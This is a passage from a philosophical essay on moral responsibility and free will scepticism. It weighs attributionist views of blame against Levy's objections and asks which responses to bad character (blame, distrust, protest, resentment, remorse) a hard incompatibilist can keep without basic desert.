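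Levy thinks attributionists already accept one case of moral fault without blame, because they do not blame people for faults that come from a passing mental illness. Smith answers that if a man attacks her during a severe delusion, she will not assess him in moral terms at all, because the attack does not reflect his judgments. The man then has no moral fault, so Levy's example does not show that someone can have a moral fault without being blamed for it.

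He does better against the argument from justification. When I challenge a man's racist views, I point out a flaw that he may be able to correct. I might also point out a harm that he had unknowingly caused and could still put right, without blaming him for it. Once he understands the objection to his views, he has some control over them and is responsible for them from then on, but it does not follow that he was responsible all along.

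Smith had also argued from an occasion when she forgot a close friend's birthday. Both of them felt that she ought to apologise, though she had not chosen to forget. Levy replies that an apology may be a way of denying responsibility. A passenger who steps on someone's foot in a crowded subway says, "Sorry, I lost my balance," to show that he meant no harm. Levy thinks that if Smith could not reasonably have done anything to make remembering more likely, her apology only reassured her friend that she still cared. Smith answers that friends expect each other to remember birthdays, not merely to take steps that make remembering more likely. She adds that she might also forget to take the steps, and Levy would then have to ask whether she could have taken steps to remember those.

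Smith and Scanlon say that attitudes differ from height because attitudes are in principle responsive to a person's judgments. Levy objects by imagining that humans are one of the few intelligent species in the galaxy whose height is not responsive in this way. Martian attributionists would then hold us responsible for being short, on the grounds that height is the sort of thing judgment can alter. He compares this to telling a driver whose steering wheel has come off that cars are in principle controllable.

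This is a good reply to anyone who claims that people control their attitudes. But Smith can say that her argument does not rely on control. Unlike a short man's height, a racist's contempt expresses a view about other people, even if he cannot give it up.

### Gage, the fridge and the psychopath

Levy argues that people can be bad without being blameworthy, mainly by citing cases in which a bad character has an abnormal cause. The best known is that of Phineas Gage, a railway foreman. In 1848 an explosion drove an iron rod through his skull. He had been sober and hardworking and, in the usual story, became dissolute and antisocial. Historians doubt that the change was so great or lasting, but Levy's argument doesn't depend on the story's accuracy. According to Levy, Scanlon holds that we cannot attribute someone's new attitudes to him if brain damage changes him only for a time. On this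 view, if the change is permanent and he does not reject the attitudes, they are his and he is responsible for them. Gage would therefore have become responsible for his bad behaviour once it was clear that he would never recover. Levy thinks Gage had a disagreeable character after the accident but was not blameworthy for it.

Levy then replaces the iron rod with a neuroscientist who changes a man's character for the worse and is able to change it back. If only permanent changes count, whether the man is blameworthy today depends on whether she reverses the operation tomorrow. That might depend on the state of the fridge where she keeps the brain tissue she removed, and Levy thinks it absurd for anyone's responsibility to depend on that.

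An attributionist could avoid this by dropping the requirement of permanence. Smith describes a man under hypnosis who thinks "Jones is evil" whenever the phone rings, although Jones is his best friend and the thought baffles him. He isn't to blame for the thought because it doesn't reflect his own assessment of Jones. By this test, the neuroscientist's victim is responsible as soon as he really judges that other people don't matter, however long the judgment lasts. The fridge then makes no difference, but the victim is to blame for what he thinks during a single afternoon between two operations, which is not much easier to believe.

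A judgment of the man's character can reasonably depend on what happens to the tissue in the fridge. If the neuroscientist reverses the operation, the man was callous for an afternoon, and if the tissue spoils, he has become a callous man. This is no stranger than having to wait until August to find out whether a wet June was the start of a wet summer. But it would be very strange if what he deserved for that afternoon also depended on what happened to the tissue. So the example supports the distinction between character and desert more strongly than Levy himself concludes.

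Levy's third case is the psychopath. He assumes, and thinks it probably true, that psychopaths cannot understand that hurting someone always counts as a reason against an action. Scanlon does not think this excuses them, because a person who cannot see why someone's injury should count against his action still holds that it does not count. Levy objects that people cannot flout a requirement they do not understand, so a psychopath who injures people challenges their moral standing only in the sense that a tsunami does.

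To support this, Levy imagines that plants can be harmed, and that this is a reason not to tread on them. People who walk on the grass would then cause harm without knowing it, and they would not be to blame. Smith has a good answer. People who walk on the grass have no reason to think that it suffers, whereas calling someone cruel presupposes that he knows he is causing pain. The psychopath knows this but has no sense that it matters, and people disagree about whether that excuses him or just describes what is wrong with him.

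The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as an ongoing dispute. Critics of attributionism say that a person can fail to respect others without showing them disrespect, because disrespect requires understanding the norms one breaks. Some attributionists reply that blame is a kind of moral protest, which can be legitimate even if the wrongdoer cannot understand it. In *Moral ignorance and blameworthiness*, Mason (2015) considers psychopaths, ancient slave holders, Wolf's JoJo and people who behave odiously despite a normal upbringing. She grants that all of them are ignorant but thinks it far from clear that their ignorance makes them blameless.

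### Harris and the charge of disrespect

Robert Harris is a harder case for Levy than the psychopath in Levy's own example, because Harris could plainly weigh some reasons. Smith mentions that after the shootings he reportedly suggested to his accomplice that it would be amusing to dress up as police officers and tell the boys' parents that their sons were dead. He had views about what would be fun, and in forming them he gave no weight to other people's lives. Smith thinks that calling him morally flawed but not responsible for the flaw amounts to saying that he was not responsible for what he thought, which she regards as denying that he was a moral agent at all.

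She separates Harris's responsibility for becoming cruel from his responsibility for the judgments his cruelty expressed. Few people are very responsible for becoming who they are, but she thinks they must still answer for their judgments. A brutal childhood can make criticism of someone less serious without making him less responsible. Refusing to blame him means treating him as someone to manage or cure, and she thinks people would do better to blame one another for their faults than to pity one another.

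Smith adds that Harris himself rejected such pity. According to his sister, he told her that "he had his chance, he took the road to hell". But this is odd support for attributionism, because Harris was saying that he had been given a chance and had made a choice, as a volitionist would. If his opinion settles anything, it counts against the claim that having had a chance is irrelevant.

The charge of disrespect would be serious if a sceptic could only blame Harris or manage him, but she can also reason with him. She can tell him that those boys' lives mattered, ask why he thought otherwise, and take his answer seriously, while believing that his suffering would not be good in itself. This leaves open whether asking him to answer for himself already presupposes desert.

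### Whether the demand needs desert

Smith wants the book thief to explain or justify what he did, reconsider it and, if he has no defence, admit his fault and perhaps apologise. This demand makes sense only if he took the books for reasons and can think about reasons now. Neither condition requires that he deserve to suffer, and both can be met whether or not determinism is true.

Pereboom would ask wrongdoers to explain themselves because it may do some good. For Smith, criticising someone already implies a demand for an explanation, whether or not any good comes of it, so the demand applies even to the dead and to people who will never listen. A sceptic can agree if she distinguishes questions that make sense from questions worth asking. It makes sense to ask how Harris could think that two boys' lives counted for nothing, but not how he could justify his height. That was still true after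 California executed him, though nobody could ask him any more.

If the thief shrugs and walks off, a sceptic can add that he is unwilling to account for himself, which is another bad thing about him. She cannot add that he deserves it if someone now makes his life unpleasant. But the demand for justification does not support that claim either. Smith says that whether to punish someone, or even tell him off, depends on further moral considerations, including the critic's relation to him and how he has responded to his own failure.

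She also says that moral criticism supports resentment and indignation, because a moral failing challenges the standing of the people it affects. If those feelings include the belief that the wrongdoer deserves to suffer, her account does involve desert. But the idea of desert would come from the feelings, and a sceptic without those feelings could still make the demand for justification.

Adams, by contrast, speaks explicitly of desert. He says that a reproach such as "You don't really feel sorry for what you've done!" can be deserved, not merely useful. He thinks that we ought in general to treat people better than they deserve, and that it is unmerciful to keep reproaching someone who is already struggling to change, even when the reproach is deserved. Hard incompatibilists cannot accept this, since on their view there is no deserved reproach to withhold out of mercy.

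Adams's arguments are aimed at people who think that blame requires voluntary control, and they show how natural it is to reproach someone for an attitude he did not choose. But Adams claims only that determinism is no greater threat to responsibility for states of mind than to responsibility for actions, and he says that his theory could be developed in a compatibilist or an incompatibilist way. So a hard incompatibilist can agree with him about anger, ingratitude and self-righteousness, choose the incompatibilist version, and still conclude that nobody deserves reproach.

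### Whether the dispute is about a word

Adams wondered whether he and Blum disagreed only about the word "blame". He suspected they might also disagree about how people should treat one another given their involuntary faults, since blaming is a way of responding to a fault.

The attributionists Adams, Scanlon and Smith do not hold that a callous man should suffer simply because he is callous. Adams thinks that only voluntary acts and omissions may be punished, whether by the state, a university or a club. Levy reports that Scanlon also thinks control matters to whether a sanction is fair. Smith leaves punishment to separate arguments.

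This suggests that the collapse objection goes wrong by relying on two senses of "blame". In Smith's sense, to blame someone is to find that he has judged badly and to call on him to answer for it. The second premise is then true or close to it, but the third is false, because one can blame someone in this way without thinking that he deserves any harm. If "blame" instead means a hostile response that the person basically deserves, the third premise is true, but the attributionists' arguments no longer support the second. The objection works only if both premises are true of the same kind of blame, and nobody in this debate has shown that they are. Van Inwagen can still insist that "shoddy" ordinarily implies blame in the stronger sense, but he would need to argue for that.

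Critics of attributionism make much the same observation, but as an objection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Levy, Wallace and Watson among those who think that attributionist blame is too close to mere negative appraisal. Wallace, in a passage that Smith quotes, says that criticising a philosopher's views about causation is very different from blaming him for supporting racist hiring, because blame has "a quality of opprobrium" that the criticism lacks. Smith replies that the difference comes from the subject of the views, since an opinion that some races are inferior would attract just as much opprobrium as the hiring.

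She seems right about that, and a sceptic can use her reply. If opprobrium reflects how much is at stake for other people, a sceptic can feel it as strongly as anyone, and has to give it up only if it includes the thought that the philosopher ought to be made to suffer.

The two sides still disagree about more than terminology. Smith thinks a terrible upbringing can soften moral criticism of a person, because it may have made it harder for him to appreciate the value of other people's lives. His upbringing gives a hard incompatibilist no reason to call him less callous, since she thinks a trait's history does not change what the trait is. She can therefore judge his character more harshly than an attributionist would, although she thinks he deserves nothing for it.

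### What a hard incompatibilist can borrow from Levy

Levy distinguished the bad from the blameworthy in defence of volitionism, so he thought that some bad people are blameworthy and others are not. In his view, someone who knowingly takes a drug that will make her lose control of herself is responsible for what she becomes, while Gage was not responsible for what he became. Hard incompatibilists agree with him about Gage but deny that the woman who took the drug is responsible.

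| Case | Scanlon | Levy in 2005 | Hard incompatibilists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gage, if the change was permanent | Bad and blameworthy | Bad, not blameworthy | Bad, no basic desert |
| A psychopath who cannot see why hurting people matters | Bad and blameworthy | Bad, not blameworthy | Bad, no basic desert |
| A thief who knows better and chooses to steal | Bad and blameworthy | Bad and blameworthy | Bad, no basic desert |

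Hard incompatibilists can accept the distinction between having a fault and being at fault, since it does not depend on anyone being at fault. A seventeenth-century village may have contained several spiteful people and no witches, but "spiteful" and "witch" would still have meant different things. Hard incompatibilists can also use Levy's account of why we ask people to justify their attitudes, and his reading of some apologies as reassurance.

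Hard incompatibilists have a harder time drawing support from cases like Gage's. Gage seems blameless partly because he is so unlike an ordinary man who drinks too much and lets people down. Readers may excuse Gage because they have no intention of excusing the ordinary man. Smith thinks we should call someone bad but not blameworthy only "in the very rarest of circumstances", whereas a hard incompatibilist would say this of every bad person.

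The hard incompatibilist can reply that she is not putting everyone in Gage's position. On Levy's account, Gage's injury impaired his control over his impulses and his sense of how to behave, so arguing with him may have been of little use. The ordinary thief has no such injury, and one can argue with him. Both facts hold even if no one deserves blame. But they do not show that the thief doesn't deserve it, so she has to rely on Pereboom's or Strawson's argument for that.

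In 2005 Levy rejected an argument very like Strawson's. He granted that nobody chooses to have the capacity for moral choice, but did not think it followed that nobody is responsible for using it. As he put it, he may not be responsible for being in the "responsibility ballpark", but he is responsible for what he does there. A hard incompatibilist has to deny the second claim.

Levy himself later came to deny moral responsibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his Luck Pincer argument, on which luck undermines responsibility because luck in the circumstances of a person's decision affects what she does, or she has the values she acts on by luck, or both. The encyclopedia now counts him among the sceptics who think that life without basic desert would be possible and preferable.

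## Which responses to a bad character depend on desert

A hard incompatibilist who finds someone selfish still has to decide how to respond to him. She might think less of him, stop trusting him, drop him as a friend, tell him off or resent him. If any of these responses is appropriate only when he deserves it in the basic sense, she has to give it up.

Suppose Colin has promised to help his friend Ruth move house, but on the day he stays on the couch because he does not feel like going. He is not ill, and he remembers the promise. This is the third promise to her that he has broken this year, and the trouble he causes does not bother him. His upbringing fully explains why he is like this.

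### What counts as blame

How much a sceptic has to give up depends partly on what blame is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on blame describes it broadly as a reaction to something bad about a person or their behaviour, and philosophers disagree about which reactions count.

Some think that to blame Colin is simply to judge him. Michael Zimmerman compares it to finding a "debit" in someone's moral ledger. Wallace thinks blame is an emotion, such as resentment or indignation. Scanlon, in *Moral Dimensions* (2008), thinks we blame a person when we judge that his attitudes have damaged our relationship with him and we change how we relate to him in response. If a friend makes cruel jokes about you at a party, for example, you might stop confiding in him or demand an apology. Smith objects that people can also change a relationship by showing the offender extra love, which isn't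 blame. She defines blame as a kind of protest.

In *Blame as Attention*, Chislenko concludes that blame is attention to something as a source of badness. He reaches this view by considering how varied blame is. People blame the dead, vending machines and faulty brakes as well as their friends, and they do it by forming beliefs, getting angry, shouting or withdrawing. A typical case is a parent who finds the couch covered in food, points at her son or the dog and says "You did this." Officials who blamed algae for turning an Olympic diving pool green were doing the same sort of thing.

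Brink and Nelkin, in *The Nature and Significance of Blame*, look for what is common to all blame of responsible people. They doubt that judging someone blameworthy is enough, since you can sensibly say that you think someone blameworthy but do not blame him. They also doubt that resentment is necessary, since people blame politicians who died long ago. Blame also doesn't have to be communicated. A woman may discover that she has silently blamed her parents for years, but it would be odd to discover that she had silently promised them something. Brink and Nelkin conclude that blame is an aversive attitude based on a judgment that the person is blameworthy.

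| Definition of blame | Ruth blames Colin if she | Does this need basic desert? |
|---|---|---|
| A judgment | concludes that he let her down without an excuse | No |
| A changed relationship (Scanlon) | stops relying on him | Only if she thinks he deserves the loss |
| An emotion (Wallace) | resents him | Yes, if resentment includes the thought that he deserves it |
| A protest (Smith) | tells him that she does not accept what he did | No, though a harsh protest may |
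| Attention to a source of badness (Chislenko) | keeps thinking of him as the reason her wardrobe is still on the pavement | No |
| Aversion based on a judgment of blameworthiness (Brink and Nelkin) | dislikes him for it and thinks he is to blame | It depends on what "blameworthy" means |

The last row gives Brink and Nelkin's view that a person is blameworthy if he had a fair opportunity to avoid doing wrong and did not take it. A sceptic can agree that Colin had the abilities and the free afternoon that a fair opportunity requires, but deny that they make him deserve anything.

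### Cold blame

The legal scholar Nicola Lacey and the philosopher Hanna Pickard, who take clinical practice as a model for courts, distinguish detached from affective blame. Detached blame is a judgment that someone is responsible for a wrong and has no excuse. Affective blame is the hostility that often goes with it, including anger, contempt and the wish to retaliate. So it seems that sceptics could simply keep the judgment and drop the hostility.

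Gardner, in *Why Blame?*, thinks there is something in between. If Ruth coolly loses faith in Colin or stops admiring him, he has gone down in her estimation, and Gardner thinks she already blames him, even though she has no feelings on the subject. Strong feelings may follow, but they are a consequence of the blame, as when someone says that he will always blame a man for what happened and will therefore always hate him.

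Gardner also argues that anyone who judges character must judge people blameworthy. In his view, a character trait exists only to the extent that a person's actions show it, so someone who has never had a chance to be dishonest is not yet dishonest. An action shows a fault only if it reflects badly on the person, which happens when he goes against good reasons without justification or excuse. Gardner calls a person who does this blameworthy. So if Ruth calls Colin unreliable, she must also think him blameworthy for something.

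The claim about traits is doubtful, since a man who would betray anyone for money seems corrupt even if nobody has yet offered him any. But a sceptic can still accept the conclusion, because being blameworthy in Gardner's sense implies so little. He applies the idea to someone who stays in the pub for one more drink and misses the last train home, and he thinks bad lyre playing similarly reflects badly on the player. Nobody thinks either of them ought to suffer for it. Gardner calls scepticism about responsibility a "blind alley", because people who were not responsible for their actions would have no special reason to care about those actions. Hard incompatibilists avoid this objection because they deny only basic desert and still regard Colin's broken promises as his own.

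### Menges's test

Menges (2022), in *The Kind of Blame Skeptics Should Be Skeptical About*, looks for the kind of blame that sceptics need to reject. He thinks it must meet three conditions. Scepticism about it must not be obviously false, as it would be if blame were only the belief that someone did something bad. It must be common enough that giving it up would change everyday life. And it must be unjust, other things being equal, to blame people in this way if they are not blameworthy.

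Punishment fails the second condition, since people seldom set out to harm their friends. According to Menges, Pereboom's account of blame fails the third. On that account, blame is anger at someone together with the belief that he deserves it. Suppose that Ruth sits in her car, furious with Colin, and then remembers that she never told him the date of the move. Her anger was a mistake, but Colin knows nothing about it and has suffered no injustice. Even if she had expressed it in a painting, she would not have wronged him.

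Menges bases his own account on claims. Colin has a claim against Ruth that she not scream at him, which means he can legitimately demand that she not do it, and she owes him an apology if she does. There are three ways her screaming at him might not wrong him.

- Something more important may override his claim. Kidnappers might have threatened to kill Ruth's children unless she screamed at him.
- He may have waived it. He might have told her to shout as much as she liked if it would make her feel better.
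- He may have forfeited it by breaking his promise knowingly and of his own accord.

Sceptics should reject only responses that rely on forfeiture. Menges defines these as responses that would violate a person's claim if he had not waived or forfeited it and nothing overrode it. They must also involve the thought that he forfeited the claim through his bad conduct and how he was when he acted.

Colin has no right to complain if Ruth believes he is unreliable, since the evidence supports that belief. He has no right to her admiration either. If she admired him for his loyalty, she may stop when she discovers he has none. But he can still demand that she treat him as someone whose life matters. Thinking less of him as a friend does not entitle her to ignore him if he collapses in the street.

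Distrust is a prediction, or a precaution based on one. Ruth books removal men next time because Colin probably won't come. Brink and Nelkin make a similar point about fear of a wrongdoer, which is not blame because it responds to the danger he poses. People can also use distrust as a penalty. If Colin keeps his promises for a few years, the precaution is no longer needed, but someone who wanted to punish him for the past might go on distrusting him.

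### Withdrawing friendship and favours

Menges thinks that Ruth may choose not to invite Colin to her birthday party, because nobody has a claim to an invitation. Sommers (2007), in *The Objective Attitude*, also thinks sceptics may avoid bad people. Even if everyone deserves forgiveness in the end, he writes, "Bad people are still bad people", and we would rather not spend time with all of them.

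Vaidyanathan (2023), in *Responsibility Skeptics Should Be More Skeptical*, argues that Menges lets sceptics keep too much, and gives two examples.

- An acquaintance tells a racist joke while you are both at a party, and within days he wants to borrow your kayak. You would normally agree, although it is inconvenient, but you refuse because of the joke.
- A neighbour gets behind with her mortgage after buying a luxury car and asks for help. Another neighbour needs help because fuel prices have suddenly risen. You cannot help both, so you help the one with the fuel bills, because the other should not have bought the car.

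Neither the acquaintance nor the neighbour with the car has a claim to your help, so neither has forfeited one. Yet in both cases you make someone worse off because of what they did, and Vaidyanathan thinks this is exactly the kind of blame sceptics dispute. The joke or the purchase would no longer seem much of a reason to refuse if you learned that a brain tumour had caused it. Sceptics think determinism is like the tumour, so they should object to these refusals too.

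Vaidyanathan argues that refusing someone a kayak can be unjust even if he has no claim to it, though this sounds odd. It would be unjust, for example, to refuse a man the kayak because he is black. This would violate his claim that you not withhold it in a way that misrepresents his worth. Refusing him because of a bad action for which he is not to blame would violate the same claim.

Vaidyanathan therefore proposes a wider test, the Defeat of Interests View. A person's interests give us reasons against responses that are bad for him. The view covers any such response that relies on his falling short, and on his state when he did so, to defeat those reasons. It would cover building a wall on your own land to block the joker's view of the lake, even if you had every right to build there.

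The tumour might remove the man's desert, but it might also mean that the joke did not show what he thinks of black people. To separate the two, suppose instead that he is a convinced racist because his parents brought him up as one. You might still not want to do him favours because you dislike him. Vaidyanathan allows that refusing someone for this reason does not express the view that he is less worthy. So a sceptic can refuse to lend him the kayak because she wants little to do with racists, but she has to lend it if her only reason for refusing is that he ought to go without.

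According to Vaidyanathan, Pereboom makes a similar distinction about Scanlon's kind of blame. A changed relationship may be appropriate because it fits the facts about what the other person is like, or because he deserves the change in the basic sense. A sceptic can accept only the first reason.

The neighbour with the car is a harder case. Her extravagance has not wronged you, and you need not dislike her for it. You might still refuse because she would probably get into debt again, or because you do not want to encourage others. But if you refuse only because she brought it on herself, you are treating her need as less important than the other neighbour's, and a hard incompatibilist has no basis for that. People often decide whom to help this way, so Vaidyanathan is right that scepticism should change more than how we rebuke and punish people. Ruth can drop Colin because his company has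 become a burden to her, but she cannot justify it by treating his loneliness as if it no longer counts.

### Telling him off

If Ruth waits for a quiet moment, tells Colin calmly that she does not accept what he did and asks to talk about it, a sceptic has no grounds to object under Menges's test, because Colin has no claim against being spoken to like that. But if she screamed at him and he told her to stop, she would probably get angrier, and Menges thinks the best explanation would be that she believes he has lost the right to object.

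A sceptic cannot believe that, but she might say that he has waived the right. Close friends arguably give each other permission to be blunt, within limits. This relies on consent, and D. Justin Coates argues in *Hard Incompatibilism and the Participant Attitude* (2019) that hard incompatibilists cannot make sense of consent, of the obligations that promises create, or of what is wrong with interfering in people's lives for their own good. All three seem to require that a person's choices have a special authority. Pereboom's own argument makes the worry more pressing. If neuroscientists pressed a button to make Professor Plum agree to an operation, his consent would be worthless, and Pereboom finds no relevant difference between that case and an ordinary life in a deterministic world. The best reply is that he finds none relevant to desert, whereas consent protects people's settled wishes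 from others who would override them. Its validity depends on whether the patient understands the operation and whether her answer expresses what she wants, not something a neuroscientist has just made her want. An ordinary patient can meet these conditions whatever made her the person she is. Likewise, Colin's promise can bind him, if anyone has obligations at all, because he knowingly led Ruth to rely on him.

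### Whether a vice could deserve suffering

A believer in desert might not care how Colin became selfish, and say that a person with a bad character deserves pain just because that character is bad. Latham examines this idea in *Determinism, Randomness and Value*, but avoids terms like "responsible" and "blame" because compatibilists and incompatibilists mean different things by them. Latham asks instead about "desert principles", according to which the intrinsic goodness of a person's pleasure or pain depends on his virtue or vice. Intrinsic goodness excludes useful effects, such as deterring others.

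The argument adapts a myth from Plato's *Republic*, in which souls spend a thousand years after death in joy or misery, depending on how they lived, and then choose their next lives. In Latham's version, you are a soul waiting to be born, and you cannot choose your life. Someone assigns you one at random, and a full description of it from birth to death already exists. You get the life of a cunning serial killer. You then learn that after this life you will suffer years of misery to match its viciousness. Nobody else will ever know about this suffering, and it will be your last experience. Latham expects you to think that the suffering would only add to the injustice of having to live that life.

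Since readers may be picturing an innocent soul trapped inside a killer, Latham replaces the souls with four-year-olds. A kindergarten teacher tells each child how his life will go, and then everyone forgets. It still seems bad for some of these children to suffer in secret at the end of wicked lives they did not choose. If so, pain in the middle of their lives cannot be good in itself either. Otherwise it would be good even if the life ended at that moment and everyone forgot the pain. Latham concludes that virtue and vice are as irrelevant to what people should suffer as height or beauty. A child's suffering would hardly become good if a roll of the dice had settled whether he became a killer.

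The intuition may come partly from the innocence of the child in the story, who has done nothing yet. A defender of desert can reply that the killer, not the child, will suffer. Latham responds by comparing the mistakes each side might be making. Someone who thinks the killer's secret misery is good may be unable to forget how useful punishment usually is. It is harder to say what mistake you would be making if you were moved by the fact that nobody chooses a whole life. This gives Latham some advantage, but it will not persuade someone who feels sure that cruelty deserves pain.

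Latham also says that if we had pleasure to give people at the end of their lives, it should go first to those who had enjoyed their lives least, however they had behaved. Robert Harris would presumably be among the first to receive it. Few people would welcome this conclusion, but it is hard to avoid if vice has no bearing on what people should enjoy or suffer.

### Resentment and the objective attitude

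A response can depend on desert without being unjust. Menges doubts that resentment is ever unjust, because it can stay private. But if Pereboom is right that resentment includes the belief that its target deserves it, a sceptic who resents Colin holds a belief she thinks is false. This gives her good enough reason to give up her resentment, even if Colin never finds out.

Giving up resentment may mean giving up other attitudes that are part of ordinary relationships. In "Freedom and Resentment" (1962), P. F. Strawson, Galen Strawson's father, contrasted two ways of regarding people. In ordinary relationships we have what he called reactive attitudes, such as resentment, gratitude and forgiveness, which respond to other people's good or ill will. Sometimes we take an objective attitude instead, as we may towards small children or people with schizophrenia. We then see someone as a person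 to manage or treat, and can at most pretend to quarrel or reason with them. Strawson thought people could not take this attitude all the time. Wolf thinks it would be terrible if they did, because they would choose friends much as they now choose clothes or furniture.

Pereboom denies that hard incompatibilism requires the objective attitude. Sommers thinks it does, but that the attitude is much less bleak than Strawson and Wolf suppose. On his definition, the attitude commits us only to seeing people as natural beings who cannot deserve praise or blame. Pereboom and Sommers may therefore disagree mainly about how to use the term "objective attitude". If the objective attitude excludes reasoning with people, Ruth need not adopt it towards Colin, since she can ask him why he stayed at home and listen to his answer.

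Sommers describes how a woman called Sally might live with this attitude. When a stranger drives to her house to return her lost wallet, Sally can be warmly grateful that such people exist and appreciate this one, without thinking that the stranger earned it. She can love her husband even though she knows that heredity and experience caused him to love her. Sommers points out that people love their dogs while knowing that breeders selected dogs for affection. He uses the comparison only to show that love can be real even if nobody freely gave it.

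One of Sommers's comparisons goes too far. In it, Sally thinks that a burglar could have refrained from robbing her only in the sense that a tree could have refrained from falling on her house. But somebody might have talked the burglar out of it, which is impossible with a tree. Sommers does not need the comparison, since he accepts that people sometimes respond to reasons.

### Sorrow and disappointment

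Pereboom suggests replacing resentment and indignation with hurt, disappointment and sorrow, and a resolve to oppose the wrong or mend the relationship. Ruth can be sad that Colin cares so little and determined not to let it happen again.

Wallace thinks this would lose something, because resentment and indignation express a commitment to morality in a way that no other response can. He thinks they do so because they are about one person's wronging another, whereas people can be sad about a broken clock. Menges (2014), in *How Not to Defend Moral Blame*, replies that anger can be about all sorts of things too. Indignation is anger about a wrong to someone else, and people feel a matching kind of sadness when they hear that the rich do not give to the needy. When a friend betrays a confidence, part of what saddens us is that he has wronged us. English has no word for this kind of sadness,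 but people can have a feeling without a word for it, as English speakers presumably felt schadenfreude before they borrowed the word.

Critics may still object that sadness lacks condemnation. Menges answers that if condemnation is a negative moral evaluation, sadness about a wrong contains it. If it is a wish to confront the wrongdoer and make him feel bad, sadness lacks it, but Menges doubts that this is a loss, since confrontation often makes people defiant. He mentions Gandhi and Martin Luther King as people who may have fought injustice without blaming their opponents. He adds that a sad person could also want to teach someone a lesson without getting angry. A sceptic can want this only if she really hopes that Colin will learn something.

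Most people may be unable to feel sorrow on the spot. Shaun Nichols, who defends anger in *After Incompatibilism* (2007), distinguished narrow-profile responses, which are immediate, from wide-profile responses, which are slower and leave room for reflection. Pereboom uses the distinction to say what sceptics can hope for. When someone close to us wrongs us badly, we may be unable to do much about our immediate anger, but over the following weeks we may be able to weaken it, or at least refuse to treat it as a reason to hurt the person. Ruth may be furious on the pavement beside her wardrobe, but a month later she has some choice about whether to go over what happened again.

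Ruth can be disappointed in Colin without thinking that he deserves to suffer. If she merely expected him to come, as she expects a bus, her disappointment involves no moral judgment. If she thinks that he owed it to her to come, she relies on an obligation, which a sceptic may or may not be able to accept. But a parent who says "I'm not angry, I'm disappointed" may intend the words to hurt more than shouting would. If she says this to cause her child pain that she thinks he deserves, she is punishing him.

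Contempt need not include any belief about desert. Nietzsche, for example, despised people who he thought could not have been otherwise. Hard incompatibilism therefore does not show that contempt is mistaken in the way that resentment is. Sommers hopes that people who see their own good qualities as luck will feel less disdain for those who lack them. That seems likely, but it is only a prediction about their feelings. The stronger objection is that contempt easily turns into treating a person's interests as unimportant. A free will sceptic cannot justify this by pointing to the person's bad character, which she regards as bad luck.

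### Guilt and remorse

Sceptics have to ask the same questions about their own faults. Suppose Colin finally sees what he has been like and feels terrible. If he thinks he deserves to feel terrible, a hard incompatibilist must say he is wrong, though it would be strange to tell him to cheer up.

Sommers thinks that Colin can treat the feeling as a signal that the action was regrettable and resolve not to repeat it, without needing to lie awake replaying the day in his head. In *The Stance of Moral Protest*, a chapter of his *Wrongdoing and the Moral Emotions* (2021), Pereboom defines guilt as involving the thought that its pain is basically deserved. Regret is also a painful response to one's own wrongdoing, but it does not involve that thought.

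These proposals explain how painful feelings can do some good, but sometimes such feelings do none. Vilhauer (2004), in *Hard Determinism, Remorse, and Virtue Ethics*, considers people who feel remorse but never act on it, or who have no chance to make amends. If remorse is a punishment, theirs seems pointless unless they deserve it.

Vilhauer thinks that remorse is not a punishment. To understand fully that you have wronged someone, you have to understand how you made her suffer, and a good person who understands this suffers with her. People suffer with their friends in the same way, and nobody thinks that they deserve to. Someone alone on a desert island would still grieve over a loved one's pain, even though he could do nothing about it. Wronging someone also creates an unwelcome bond with her, and we expect the wrongdoer to care. If a man's partner of ten years is in terrible pain, and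 you say that it must be hard for him as well, it would be callous of him to ask why, since he is not the one in pain. Vilhauer thinks that a violent criminal without remorse is callous in the same way.

A retributivist might say that this is not what people now mean by remorse. Vilhauer doubts that the ordinary feeling always includes desert, and thinks remorse without it would keep most of what matters. His account explains the remorse of Colin, who can picture Ruth on the pavement, better than it explains remorse for wrongs that hurt nobody's feelings. If Colin had secretly read Ruth's diary and she never found out, he would have no suffering to share. He might still be ashamed of himself, but Vilhauer's account does not explain why he should be.

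### Blame as protest

Pereboom wants sceptics to do more than feel sorry. He still accepts a forward-looking kind of blame, which Ruth uses when she asks Colin why he did not come and whether he thinks that was all right. It aims at protection, reconciliation and what Pereboom calls moral formation, which here means helping Colin become more considerate.

In his 2021 book, Pereboom describes blame as a stance of moral protest. Ruth takes up this stance for these reasons and to restore her integrity as a victim. The last reason gives her grounds to protest even if Colin will never change. If she says nothing when he lets her down for the third time, she may start to accept his view that her time does not matter.

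Critics can object that usefulness is the wrong kind of reason for blaming anyone. Gardner argues that we should judge an attitude by whether it fits its object, just as we should believe what is believable and not what it would be helpful to believe. But he thinks efficacy is a good standard for reproach, because reproach is an action. Protest is also an action, since people can decide to protest or to stop. So Gardner's objection would count against defending resentment as useful, but it counts much less against Pereboom's defense of protest.

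Brink and Nelkin have a different objection to defining blame by what it achieves. Some research suggests that children learn moral norms better when parents and teachers do not blame them. If blaming turned out to be counterproductive, it would be odd to conclude that parents who seemed to blame their children had never done so. This objection is less of a problem for Pereboom if he is recommending a practice rather than defining the word, because a sceptic who learned that protest made children worse should stop protesting to them.

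Blaming an innocent person might also deter others or comfort a victim, so the aims of protest do not by themselves rule it out. The best safeguard is that a protest is about something the person did. Ruth cannot honestly protest against what Colin did if she knows that he was in hospital that day and so did not do it. This rules out insincere accusations only if there are independent reasons against lying, which most sceptics can accept.

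Protest can also hurt. Someone who believes in desert can say that Colin forfeited his claim against harsh words when he broke his promise. A sceptic has to count the hurt as a reason against protesting, and choose the gentlest protest that is likely to work. If only shouting would get Colin's attention, the good it would do might override his claim, and Ruth could then shout at him without wronging him. But Menges thinks that when we override someone's claim, they can expect us to explain ourselves afterwards. So if Ruth is a hard incompatibilist, she owes Colin an explanation for shouting, even though he broke the promise.

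## Whether people separate bad character from blame

Ruth can follow the sceptic's advice about Colin only if she can think him selfish without wanting him to suffer for it. Psychologists have gathered a good deal of evidence about whether people can do this. The evidence can't settle what Colin deserves, because people could be mistaken whether they combine judgments of character and blame or keep them apart. It still matters to sceptics, because van Inwagen's complaint about the word "shoddy" depends on what people ordinarily mean by such words, and because there is little use in recommending a way of thinking that nobody can maintain.

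### The man who beat the cat

In *Moral signals, public outrage, and immaterial harms*, Tannenbaum, Uhlmann and Diermeier (2011) asked 68 students to compare two men who have just learned that their girlfriends were unfaithful. One flies into a rage and beats up his girlfriend, while the other beats up his girlfriend's cat.

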